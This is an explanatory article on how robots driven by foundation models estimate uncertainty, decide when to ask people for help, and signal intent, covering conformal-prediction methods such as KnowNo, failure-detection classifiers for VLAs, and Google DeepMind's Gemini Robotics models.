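# How robots driven by foundation models signal uncertainty, ask for help and explain their actions

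## Robot policies, and what they can tell the people around them

A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction it receives, into actions. For decades engineers wrote policies by hand or trained each one for a single job. Many current policies start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Robots with these policies can often carry out instructions given in ordinary words, including ones that no engineer planned for.

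A robot driven by a foundation model gives little sign that it is about to make a mistake. Its arm moves as smoothly toward the wrong bowl as toward the right one. Researchers try to give people some warning by having robots signal uncertainty, ask for help and explain their actions through speech, gesture, displays or motion. Which signals a robot can give, and when, depends first on the design of its policy.

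### Planners, VLAs and layered systems

In one common design, a language model acts as the planner. It receives the instruction and a description of the scene, picks the next step in words ("pick up the bowl"), and leaves the movement to a separate controller, such as a trained grasping skill or ordinary motion-planning code. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, can plan directly from the camera picture. Both kinds of model output text, so asking the user a question can be one of the possible next steps, alongside "open the microwave". Software can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the different steps before the robot moves. Once the controller takes over, the planner gets no information about how the movement went unless another component reports it.

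A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and directly produces robot movements. Many VLAs produce them in action chunks, which are short sequences of movements that the model outputs all at once for the robot to execute. A chunk might hold 50 successive targets for the joints and gripper and last about a second, after which the model takes in a new image and outputs the next chunk. A plain VLA can output only movements, not language, so if someone tells it to fetch a bowl from an empty counter, it will still output a chunk.

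Any signal from a VLA therefore needs an added mechanism. Engineers can measure how much the model's candidate movements disagree, or add a second model to detect problems. They can train the VLA to write a reasoning trace, which is text that it produces before or while acting. They can also shape the robot's motion so that onlookers can infer its goal early, which roboticists call legibility. Chunks can delay a signal, because a robot that checks for problems only between chunks will finish the current one first.

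In layered systems, a high-level VLM can call a VLA as one of its tools. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) splits such a robot into three roles. System 2 interprets the request, chooses what to do and checks the result. System 1 supplies skills, including VLAs, and System 0 stabilizes and controls the body in real time. Most opportunities to communicate arise in System 2, which can act, look again, ask for clarification, retry, replan or stop at each decision.

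Grid Robotics gives the example of a robot asked to fetch a cup. A grasping skill reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. System 2 attributes the miss to a grasp point hidden by the cup's handle, looks from another side and tries a different grasp. The robot could also tell the user about the miss at this point, but only because the system checked the skill's report against the camera image. The user can also interrupt the robot, for example by calling out that they meant the blue cup. A fast event monitor then interrupts System 2, which must confirm that the arm has stopped before it sends a conflicting command.

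How often such moments come up depends on how System 2 controls the body. System 2 may call a skill, send movement targets straight to System 0, or write a short program that runs on its own. A program can execute several actions before System 2 makes another decision, so the robot may be late to signal a doubt that arises partway through. By contrast, the VLM in *VoLo* (2026), a system from NVIDIA, can interrupt a VLA in the middle of a movement.

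The distinction between the designs is also becoming less clear. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an early evaluation in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra outperformed trained policies on many robotics benchmarks without task-specific fine-tuning. Such a model can write questions as easily as commands, but it is unclear whether it will ask them at the right time.

### One instruction, five situations

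Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "put the bowl in the microwave". The same six words can go with quite different situations.

| In the kitchen | Condition | A response that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Two bowls stand on the counter | Ambiguity: the instruction fits several actions and the robot cannot tell which one the person means | A question to the person |
| One bowl, of a shape that the gripper often drops | Inability: the goal is clear but the policy cannot reliably achieve it | A warning, or a request for a hand |
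| One bowl, out of sight behind a cereal box | Perceptual uncertainty: the robot lacks information that it could gather | A look from another angle |
| No bowl anywhere | False premise: the instruction assumes something untrue | Leaving the instruction undone and explaining why |
| One bowl, in plain view and easy to grip, with somebody standing by the microwave | Intent: the robot is fine, but the bystander needs to know where the arm is going | Motion or a light that shows the destination |

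A remedy for one row does little for another. Asking "which bowl?" won't stop the gripper from dropping the bowl, and even the best camera angle won't settle which of two bowls the person meant.

The rows are harder for a robot to distinguish than the table suggests. A bowl behind a cereal box and no bowl at all can produce exactly the same first image, and the robot has to search to find out which is the case. A robot may also be unable to carry out a step that its planner rates highly. "Pick up the bowl" may be the correct next step, and the language model may give it a high probability, but the robot can still drop the bowl because that probability doesn't account for its grip. A single "confidence" number combines these different problems, so a robot that has only that number can detect that something may be wrong but can't determine which kind of help to request.

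In the bystander's case, the robot is not uncertain. If it signaled only when uncertain, the person at the microwave would not know where the arm was going until it got there.

### Estimating, deciding, and choosing a form

A robot must take three steps to turn a condition into a useful signal, though much of the writing on the subject conflates them. First, it must estimate the condition, for instance as a probability that the grasp will fail. Then it must decide whether that estimate justifies interrupting someone, using a rule or classifier called the help trigger. Last, it must give the signal a form, such as a spoken question, a line on a screen, a pause or a pointing gesture. A robot can do one step well and another badly, for example by estimating accurately but asking too often, or by asking at the right moment in words that nobody understands.

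The estimate is useful to the later steps only if it is consistently related to what actually happens. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a policy assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 grasps, it is calibrated at that level if about 95 succeed, and overconfident by 15 percentage points if 80 do.

The 15-point gap affects whether the robot asks for help. Suppose a question takes ten seconds of the person's time, a dropped bowl takes two minutes to sweep up, and asking always prevents the drop. Asking then saves time on average whenever the chance of a drop exceeds 10/120, or about 8%. At a stated confidence of 95%, the robot puts that chance at 5%, so it follows its rule as designed and goes ahead without asking. If the true chance is 20%, going ahead leads to an average of 24 seconds of sweeping, compared with ten seconds for the question.

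Calibration alone isn't enough, though. A policy that states 80% on every grasp and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration and gives no clue as to which grasps to ask about. An estimate also has to separate the good attempts from the bad ones. (One statistical method, conformal prediction, avoids relying on the raw confidence figures by using past labelled cases to build sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate.)

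To judge the decision step, researchers need to measure interruptions as well as successes, because a robot could reach a high success rate by having a person do everything. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps in each run at which the robot has stopped or is requesting help, averaged over all runs. If a robot waits for help for six seconds of a one-minute run and not at all in the next run, its rate over the two is 5%. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* adds that such results are highly sensitive to calibration and to the choice of threshold, so it is risky to compare intervention rates between papers that set these differently.

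Tests of software agents, not robots, provide some direct evidence that deciding when to ask for help is a skill of its own. In *HiL Bench*, models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had complete information. When they had to judge when to ask, they solved only 4–24%, even though they had a tool for asking a human. Without the tool they solved almost none, which shows that the tasks required clarification. Robot planners often build on the same kinds of model, so they probably share this weakness to some degree, but these results don't show how large the gap would be in robots.

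### What changed with pretrained policies

Early autonomous robots often combined hand-engineered components for perception, planning and control, and asking for help could be another hand-written rule. For example, a robot might stop and play a recorded request if its gripper closed on nothing three times in a row. That one rule sets the estimate (three misses), the decision (stop at the third) and the form (the recording). Such a rule can work well when the designer knows all of the robot's tasks and roughly how each can fail.

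Pretrained policies take open-ended instructions, so nobody can write that list. Training makes the problem worse, because most VLAs learn to act largely by imitating demonstrations, in which a person completes a task while operating a robot or being filmed. A demonstrator who faces two bowls already has one in mind and picks it up. People who collect the data generally want successful runs and have little use for one in which the demonstrator stops to ask a question. Since every instruction in such data is followed by movement, a policy that imitates the data faithfully will always move when given an instruction.

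*Ask-to-Clarify* describes most current VLA-based systems as following a "Listen-and-Act" paradigm, in which they simply execute instructions as if they were unambiguous. The training text of language models does at least contain many questions, which helps planners and layered systems word their own, but *HiL Bench* suggests that it helps little with judging when to ask.

### Gemini Robotics in late 2026

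Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are a current example of how a large developer handles these matters in a layered system. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a VLA that moves the robot and a VLM for "embodied reasoning", Gemini Robotics-ER. With version 1.5, Google DeepMind (2025) presented a VLA that thinks before it acts and can break a long task into shorter segments. On 30 July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the next generation, which comprises the VLA Gemini Robotics 2, the reasoning model ER 2, and On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer VLA as the company's most capable.

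ER 2 handles the conversation. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output, so something else has to produce the movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that chats with people, plans the steps and hands execution to a VLA, and that can work on the next step while the robot is still busy with the current one. Developers reach ER 2 over the network, whereas On-Device 2 is for robots that must work without a connection, and those robots would need something other than ER 2 to produce their questions.

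The July announcements come with a benchmark relevant to clarification, ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada says it measures whether a reasoning model can refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible, and request human intervention when uncertain. It therefore covers both the estimate and the decision to ask for help, and is about as close to this subject as a developer's benchmark has come. Neither announcement gives a score for asking in its text. Both refer readers to a separate safety technical report, as does the model card for its "uncertainty resolution evaluations". The announcements alone are evidence that DeepMind tests for well-timed requests, but not of how well ER 2 makes them.

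Progress reports are better supported by measurements, at least for the accuracy of the estimate. Hansen and Xu had ER 2 sort video frames into five bands of task completion, from 0–20% up to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A robot that announced its progress on this basis would name the wrong band more than four times in ten, though being one band out may do little harm. The model did better at finding the exact moment of a key event, with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size matters little when a robot announces that a light bulb is in, but it matters more when coffee is nearing the rim of a cup. Both tests measure how well the model follows a video, not how well people understand the robot's reports.

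The claim about explanations has less support. According to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the model "can explain its approach while performing an action", and users can redirect it without technical language. The page reports no test of either ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, on the newer VLA, covers hands, balance and whole-body control but doesn't mention dialogue, questions or progress reports. That omission makes sense if ER handles the dialogue. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes that split in a factory trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz. ER tracked the workflow while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid that sorted metal brackets into containers in the order the production line needed them. The success rate was 96%, though DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. At that rate,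 a person or another system would still need to notice a failure in about one attempt in 25.

DeepMind has tested behaviour near people more directly. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. They also report that it outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on benchmarks of human proximity. Stopping protects the bystander, but someone who sees a robot freeze cannot tell from that alone whether it has detected them, finished the job or crashed.

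The feature is also not a guarantee. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the similar feature in the 1.5 models "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The ER 2 model card forbids use of the robotics models in safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation. This restriction fits poorly with the Gemini Robotics 2 product page, where Google DeepMind calls the ability to explain and take redirection "ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments".

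## Asking when the instruction is ambiguous

When "the bowl" could mean either of two bowls, a language-model planner assigns each a probability, so an engineer could have the robot ask which one is meant whenever the higher probability is below, say, 70%. But unless the model is well calibrated, the engineer can't tell how often the robot would pick the wrong object without asking.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that replaces the guessed cutoff with one calculated from past cases. A user chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and the robot asks for help often enough to reach it. Much of the later work on robots that ask for clarification builds on KnowNo.

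### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo takes a text description of the scene, such as a list of objects from a detector. The language model receives this description, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes, and writes four different next steps. With two bowls on the counter, these might include "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave". Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. It then gives the five options back to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each answer letter.

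The multiple-choice format removes a bias against long sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each word, so a long option scores lower than a short one even if both are equally sensible. Ren and colleagues tested sentence probabilities on instructions with vague numbers ("a few blocks"), where the options varied most in length. The robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time when it used the probabilities of the letters labelling the options.

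KnowNo forms a prediction set from every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot turns the set into a question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" The person picks the right option, or describes the action if the right answer is "not listed". If the right option is missing from the set, the person stops the robot.

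### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. Researchers first collect calibration cases, each with a scene, an instruction, the model's options and the option that the person really meant. Every case gets a score:

score = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option)

A high score means that the model assigned low confidence to the right option. For N cases and an allowed error rate ε, the researchers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the score q in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

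With 19 calibration cases and an error budget of 20%, the threshold is the 16th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.34, both stay in the set, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.81 and 0.09, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot goes ahead.

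To see why this works, imagine adding a new case from the same source to the 19. Its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 16 is 16/20, or 80%. Whenever it does, its score is at most 0.70, the model's confidence in the right option is at least 0.30, and the right option is in the set. In general:

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

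If the right option is in the set, the robot either carries it out without asking or asks and is told the right answer. The bound on how often the sets contain the right option therefore also applies to how often the robot ends up with the right plan.

A smaller error budget means more questions. With a budget of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.07, so it asks even when one option has a confidence of 0.81 and another has 0.09. Below 5%, the formula requires a 20th score, but there are only 19 cases.

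The argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model assigns low confidence to correct options, which raises the scores, lowers the threshold and produces more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this in a kitchen test with a target of 85%. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 as the planner and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E. The plan was right in 87% of cases with either model.

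The 80% in the example is also an average over all the sets of 19 cases that the researchers might have collected. About 13% of those sets would leave the true rate below 70%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and slightly lower the error rate they allow, so that the target rate holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labelling 400 one-step cases took them about an hour and a half.

### Tasks with several steps

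The ranking argument works only if the cases are interchangeable, and the steps of a single task aren't. Once a robot has put an egg on the blue plate, the egg is part of the next scene and affects the next decision. An early mistake can also lead to scenes unlike anything in the calibration data. Even if the steps were independent, 80% on each of three steps would multiply to only 51% for the whole task.

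Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case. They label the right choice at each step, assuming the robot chose correctly at every earlier step. They then score the task as one minus the model's lowest confidence in a right choice. If its confidence in the right choice is 0.92, 0.55 and 0.38 at three steps, the task's score is 0.62. They find the threshold as before.

The robot can apply the same threshold at each step without seeing future steps, because the lowest of the three confidences clears the threshold exactly when all three do. As long as the right option is always in the set, the robot stays on the right course, with or without help, and continues to encounter the kind of scenes that calibration covered. However, the lowest of several confidences is usually lower than a typical one, so the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions.

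The same technique works for other signals. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) represents each run of a two-armed robot by its highest anomaly score, because successive moments within a run depend on each other.

### Success and questions in the experiments

In the multi-step test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes, with a target of 75%. In the one-step kitchen test, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away objects, with a target of 85%. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler rule that adds options from most to least confident until their confidences reach a chosen total. They adjusted the total so that KnowNo and the simpler rule would produce correct plans equally often.

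| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | In 92% of trials, at 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Confidence total | 76% | 72% | In 100% of trials, at 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No questions | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Confidence total | 87% | 75% | In 81% of trials |
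| Kitchen | No questions | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking raised the success rate in the sorting test from 38% to 74%, but the robot interrupted the person in nearly every trial. Much of this was reasonable, because the prompt included the person's preferences for only 10 of the 28 foods, and about 96% of trials would involve at least one of the other 18. A human in the robot's place might have guessed some of the missing preferences, since most of the foods the person liked were healthy and most of the disliked ones weren't. Ren and colleagues did not measure whether people would tolerate so many questions.

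They also tested simpler ways of deciding when to ask, in a simulation where a robot moved colored blocks and bowls. In one, the model named its next action and then wrote "Certain" or "Uncertain". This performed well at some success levels, but a user can't adjust it to reach a chosen success rate, and it doesn't supply the options for a question. Having the model list all the possibly correct options did worst, with a success rate of only 35% on instructions with vague positions ("next to the green bowl"). Polling the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt worked well for less strict targets, but it took 20 times the computation, and in some scenes the model didn't pick the right option in any of the 20 attempts.

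### What the guarantee leaves out

A robot can succeed on 85% of instructions overall but on far fewer of the ambiguous ones. Suppose 70% of a household's instructions are clear and the robot always gets them right. On the other 30%, it guesses between two objects and is right half the time. It succeeds 85% of the time without ever asking a question, but its success rate would be much lower for someone who often gives ambiguous instructions.

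In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, many of which involved safety hazards. KnowNo came within half a point of its 85% target, but it was wrong or overconfident in 35.3% of the cases where it acted without asking. A user who assumed the robot had understood because it didn't ask would often be mistaken.

Ren and colleagues describe a robot that missed an ambiguity. Someone asked it to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. The model was biased toward top drawers, so KnowNo's set of options contained only the top one, and the robot used it without asking. The trial counted as a success because the person happened to mean the top drawer.

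New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists several reasons this fails in practice, including changes in the surroundings, different habits among operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors. One response is to keep adjusting the threshold while the robot is in use. The usual methods need the right answer after every decision, which a robot's owner won't supply. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends these methods to robots that receive a person's feedback only occasionally.

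KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. The sorting robot asked for help at 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times in a three-step trial. If people answered 5% of questions wrongly, roughly one trial in twelve would be affected. The extra questions that conformal prediction produces therefore carry some risk, because each one is another chance for a wrong answer.

Some questions are also harder to answer than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, note that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and so to more questions. In their system, a VLM lists visual attributes of the candidate objects, such as color and shape, and the system picks the one that would reduce the uncertainty most. With four equally likely mugs, two red and two blue, asking about color halves the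 candidates and gains one bit of information. If only one of the four has a handle, asking about handles gains 0.81 bits on average. The VLM then turns the chosen attribute into a short, easy-to-answer question.

Finally, the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen test, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, but the controller executed it successfully only about 86% of the time. The robot therefore completed 76% of tasks, short of the 85% target. The method also fails if the object detector misses one of the two bowls, because the planner then cannot detect the ambiguity.

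### Asking fewer needless questions

Conformal prediction keeps the average set small if the model's confidence is accurate. But small sets don't always mean few questions, since the robot asks one question whether the set has two options or five. The model's confidence is also often inaccurate. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies the method to a policy's possible movements, found that raw VLM probabilities were so overconfident that the sets became too large and the robot asked too often.

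Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested how well such methods tell ambiguous instructions from clear ones. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail. In one pair, the scene contains a ceramic mug and a glass mug. The clear instruction is to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug", and the ambiguous one is to pour it into "a mug". KnowNo and two other conformal methods performed poorly. Ivanova and colleagues concluded that a language model's raw output scores are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so current planners may do better.

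*AmbiK* also separates ambiguities by whether a question would be welcome. The choice of mug depends on the person's taste, so the robot should ask. Asking whether to wash vegetables before making a salad is a nuisance, because common sense settles it. Ivanova and colleagues are more tolerant of obvious questions when a wrong choice could be dangerous, as when choosing a plate for the microwave. A robot that relies on a prediction set, however, asks when the set contains two options, whether the model is unsure of the person's taste or lacks common sense.

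One alternative is to look for ambiguity inside the model. When an image shows several apples, the phrase "the apple" matches several parts of it. *CLUE* (2026) uses this by training a small network to classify an instruction as ambiguous or clear from the attention weights that link words to image regions in a VLM.

Another approach is to train the planner with the threshold in mind. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards confidence in the right action. The penalty applies only when the right action is already in the set, and it equals the amount by which the model's confidence in the most likely wrong action exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, confidences of 0.48 in the right action and 0.34 in a wrong one give a penalty of 0.04, while confidences of 0.81 and 0.09 give none. Because training changes the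 model's confidence, the researchers recalculate the threshold at intervals.

They tested this on a small model, Gemma3-1B, that guided an agent through a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes. At a 95% target, questions fell from 12.7% of steps with ordinary training to 9.7% with the new penalty, and the share of missions with no questions rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. The benefit varied with the target, with questions falling from 3.7% of steps to 1.0% at 85%, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at 96%.

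The researchers then kept the same threshold on a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Questions fell from 11.7% of steps to 6%, and success was 98.1%, still above the target. This is encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, and the new grid was smaller. The missions were fairly explicit ("put the yellow ball next to the red key"), so most of the questions probably came from the planner's weakness rather than from ambiguity.

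Some requests are too broad to clarify with a short list of next steps. *CLARA* (2026) deals with goals such as "clean this room", where the robot needs to know what the person wants the room to look like. Its chatbot asks a series of targeted questions and uses the answers to specify the result. KnowNo could ask which object to pick up first, but even many such questions might never reveal what the person means by "clean".

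Liang and colleagues had earlier reduced needless questions by giving the model better examples to reason from. They took 400 tasks for which people had marked the valid options, and had a language model explain why those options were valid. For a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples, reasons in the same way, and then either applies conformal prediction or lists the valid options itself. The conformal methods below had a target of 85%.

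| Method | Right option included | Asked | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Retrieved examples, conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Retrieved examples, model lists options | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Fixed examples, model lists options | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |

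The share of tasks in which the robot asked for help doesn't by itself show whether its questions were needed. KnowNo asked only 10 percentage points more often than the best method, but it asked in about half of the clear tasks. Having the model list the options did worst in the 2023 simulation. Here, it came close to KnowNo's success rate even with fixed examples, and it asked far fewer needless questions. The tasks differ between the two studies, but the stronger model probably explains part of the change.

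The best method in the table has no formal guarantee, but its success rate of 96.5% on 200 new tasks makes a true rate below 85% very unlikely, provided that future tasks resemble those 200. Conformal prediction relies on the same assumption. Its main advantage is that users can choose the success rate in advance and accept however many questions the robot must ask to reach it.

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, let users limit the number of questions as well as the error rate. Their method tests many combinations of the threshold and a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's confidence, and keeps only those that meet both limits on the calibration cases. If none does, the user learns before the robot starts work that the two limits are incompatible.

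Their robot also ignores ambiguity that doesn't affect its actions. If it can't tell whether someone is sorting "vegetables" or "produce", but both go in the same bin, it doesn't ask. In a simulation where two vehicles had to avoid meeting in a narrow hallway, it asked in 27% of runs, compared with 58% for KnowNo, with almost the same success. A better predictor of the other driver's choice cut that 27% to 4% with no loss of success. When a real arm sorted household objects, the gap with KnowNo was much smaller, at 87% of tasks compared with 98%.

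### Teams of robots

Each robot added to a team multiplies the number of possible joint actions. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 have about 5 × 10²¹, too many for a single planner to score. Asking a language model for four promising joint actions, as KnowNo does for one robot, becomes less reliable as the team grows. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) found that GPT-3.5's four suggestions included a valid one at 95% of steps for one robot, but only 48% for three robots and 20% for ten.

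They have the robots choose in turn instead. Each robot's language model receives the task, the earlier actions and its teammates' latest choices, and builds a prediction set over its own 28 actions. The whole team's sequence of choices counts as one calibration case, so the guarantee applies to the mission as a whole. Because each robot has its own set, the person can also see which robot needs help.

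Wang and colleagues compared this with a single planner for two robots in simulated homes. With Llama 3 8B and a 90% target, the robots asked a person for help with 8% of decisions, compared with 30% for the single planner, and planning took 4 minutes instead of 24. With the older Llama 2 7B, the rates of asking for help were 29% and 88%. In tests with GPT-3.5, teams of up to 15 robots needed help with 4.4% of decisions and produced correct plans for 94.6% of missions.

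An uncertain robot can also have its team choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help. In one mission, the first robot couldn't decide between going to a water bottle and the fridge that contained it. When a teammate chose first, its set contained only the fridge. Reordering resolved two of the five uncertain cases that Wang and colleagues tried. They turned reordering off in their main experiments, so the success rates above don't show whether the guarantee holds when a team keeps reordering until every robot is certain.

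## Asking when the policy may fail at the action

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the planner's choice of step. A robot also needs to estimate whether its policy can carry out the movement, so that it can ask for help before it drops a bowl.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) explains why it is difficult to read that estimate from the VLA's own probabilities, as KnowNo does with a planner's. A planner chooses among a few worded options, each with one probability. But a VLA such as π0-FAST writes each action chunk as a variable-length string of tokens, the small units that language models output, and no single token means "grip the bowl". Errors also build up gradually. A gripper may drift slightly with every chunk until it misses the bowl, although no single chunk looked wrong.

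Many other VLAs output continuous movements and have no token probabilities. Engineers can sample several movements from such a model and measure how much they differ, but a large difference doesn't always mean the robot is likely to fail. As *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* points out, there are several good ways to grasp a cup. If half the sampled movements reach for the handle and half for the rim, they differ a lot but may all succeed.

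Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data or the situation, for example when some demonstrators grasped a cup by the handle and others by the rim. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when no cup in its training data had the same shape. Epistemic uncertainty is the main concern when a robot is about to grasp a cup, but a 50/50 split between two tokens can come from either kind.

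### Reading the movement tokens

INSIGHT, the method that Karli and colleagues developed for π0-FAST, computes four numbers for every token:

- the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens
- the negative log-probability of the chosen token, which is high when that token was unlikely
- an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty

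The last two use the model's raw scores, because converting scores to probabilities discards information about how strong the evidence was. For the K highest-scoring tokens, the epistemic estimate is:

epistemic uncertainty = K / (total evidence + K)

If two tokens have 10 units of evidence each, their shares are 50/50 and the epistemic uncertainty is 2/22, or 0.09. With only one unit each, the shares are still 50/50, but the epistemic uncertainty is 2/4, or 0.5.

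A small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, reads the four numbers for each token in a chunk, in order. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the robot needs help at that step.

Karli and colleagues trained the classifier in two ways. With step labels, an expert looked at each camera image and planned chunk of actions, and marked the step as needing help if the chunk wouldn't advance the task. Outcome labels recorded only whether each run succeeded, so the researchers assumed during training that a successful run never needed help and a failed run needed it at least once. Outcome labels are objective and take little effort to collect, but they don't show when the robot should have asked.

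The researchers tested both versions on 160 runs of four toy-kitchen tasks, such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink. The classifier with step labels found 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its alarms were correct. With outcome labels, it found only 19% of those steps. A conformal threshold on entropy was set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. It met that target by finding 82% of them, but only 32% of its alarms were correct because the conformal guarantee doesn't limit needless requests.

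### What the alarms would mean for a user

A separate analysis counted how often each method raised an alarm, and when. The conformal threshold here was calibrated on outcomes.

| Method | Steps with an alarm, failed runs | Steps with an alarm, successful runs | Alarms per successful run | First alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | 47.2% | 4.7% | 0.71 | Step 5.6 |
| Outcome labels | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.12 | Step 7.9 |
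| Conformal threshold on entropy | 11.8% | 3.1% | 0.46 | Step 6.9 |

With step labels, a user would get about seven needless requests for help in every ten successful runs. In a failing run, the robot would ask for help at nearly every second step, about seven times in all, although a helpful answer to the first request might prevent the rest. This many requests could be acceptable when a failure could hurt someone, such as when a robot carries hot soup.

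The classifier with outcome labels would send the user about one needless request for every eight successful runs. Its first alarm in a failing run would come more than two steps later, sometimes after the robot had stopped making progress. That might suit a robot that puts toys in a box. The conformal threshold is harder to justify, because it interrupted successful runs almost four times as often as the classifier with outcome labels and raised barely more alarms in failing ones.

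All the methods did worse when the researchers moved or turned the objects or added unfamiliar ones. Across 469 such runs, the classifier with step labels found only 43% of the steps that needed help, down from 78%. It still flagged 91% of the failed runs, but the reported averages imply that it also flagged about half of the successful ones. A conformal threshold calibrated on step labels flagged every run, so its alarms did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

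The classifier did transfer to another version of the same VLA. Karli and colleagues trained it on all their toy-kitchen runs and tested it on a π0-FAST they had fine-tuned for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The classifier was correct on 82% of runs, compared with 94% for one trained on LIBERO runs.

### Judging the outcomes of possible movements

Uncertainty-aware policy steering, the method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, avoids the problem of the cup's handle and rim by comparing the movements' predicted results. The robot draws ten action sequences from its policy. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images from actions, then predicts the result of each sequence.

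The results of single chunks would look too similar to compare, so the policy and the world model alternate until they have covered a whole phase of the task, such as grasping or placing. The policy proposes a chunk, the world model predicts the next image, and the policy proposes another chunk from that image.

A VLM then describes each predicted video in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." Software merges sentences with the same meaning, so ten different grasps that all put the cup in the left bin become one option. It also adds the option "none of the above". A second VLM assigns a probability to each option, and a conformal threshold determines which stay in the prediction set.

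As in KnowNo, the robot acts if only one action remains and asks a question if several remain. It then uses the answer to check the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take control and correct the movement.

This rule can make the robot ask for the wrong kind of help. When the set contains one action and "none of the above", the robot asks the person to clarify the instruction, even if it is unsure only whether it can insert the block. The person's answer won't make the robot more precise, although the second check may then lead it to ask for a correction.

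The VLM's overconfidence is a problem here too. Suppose someone asks for the block to go in "my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten samples use the right hole. A VLM asked directly will strongly favor the right hole, although the person may be left-handed. The researchers therefore have it list possible intentions, estimate the probability of each, and judge the options separately for each intention:

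P(option) = sum over intentions of P(option given the intention) × P(intention)

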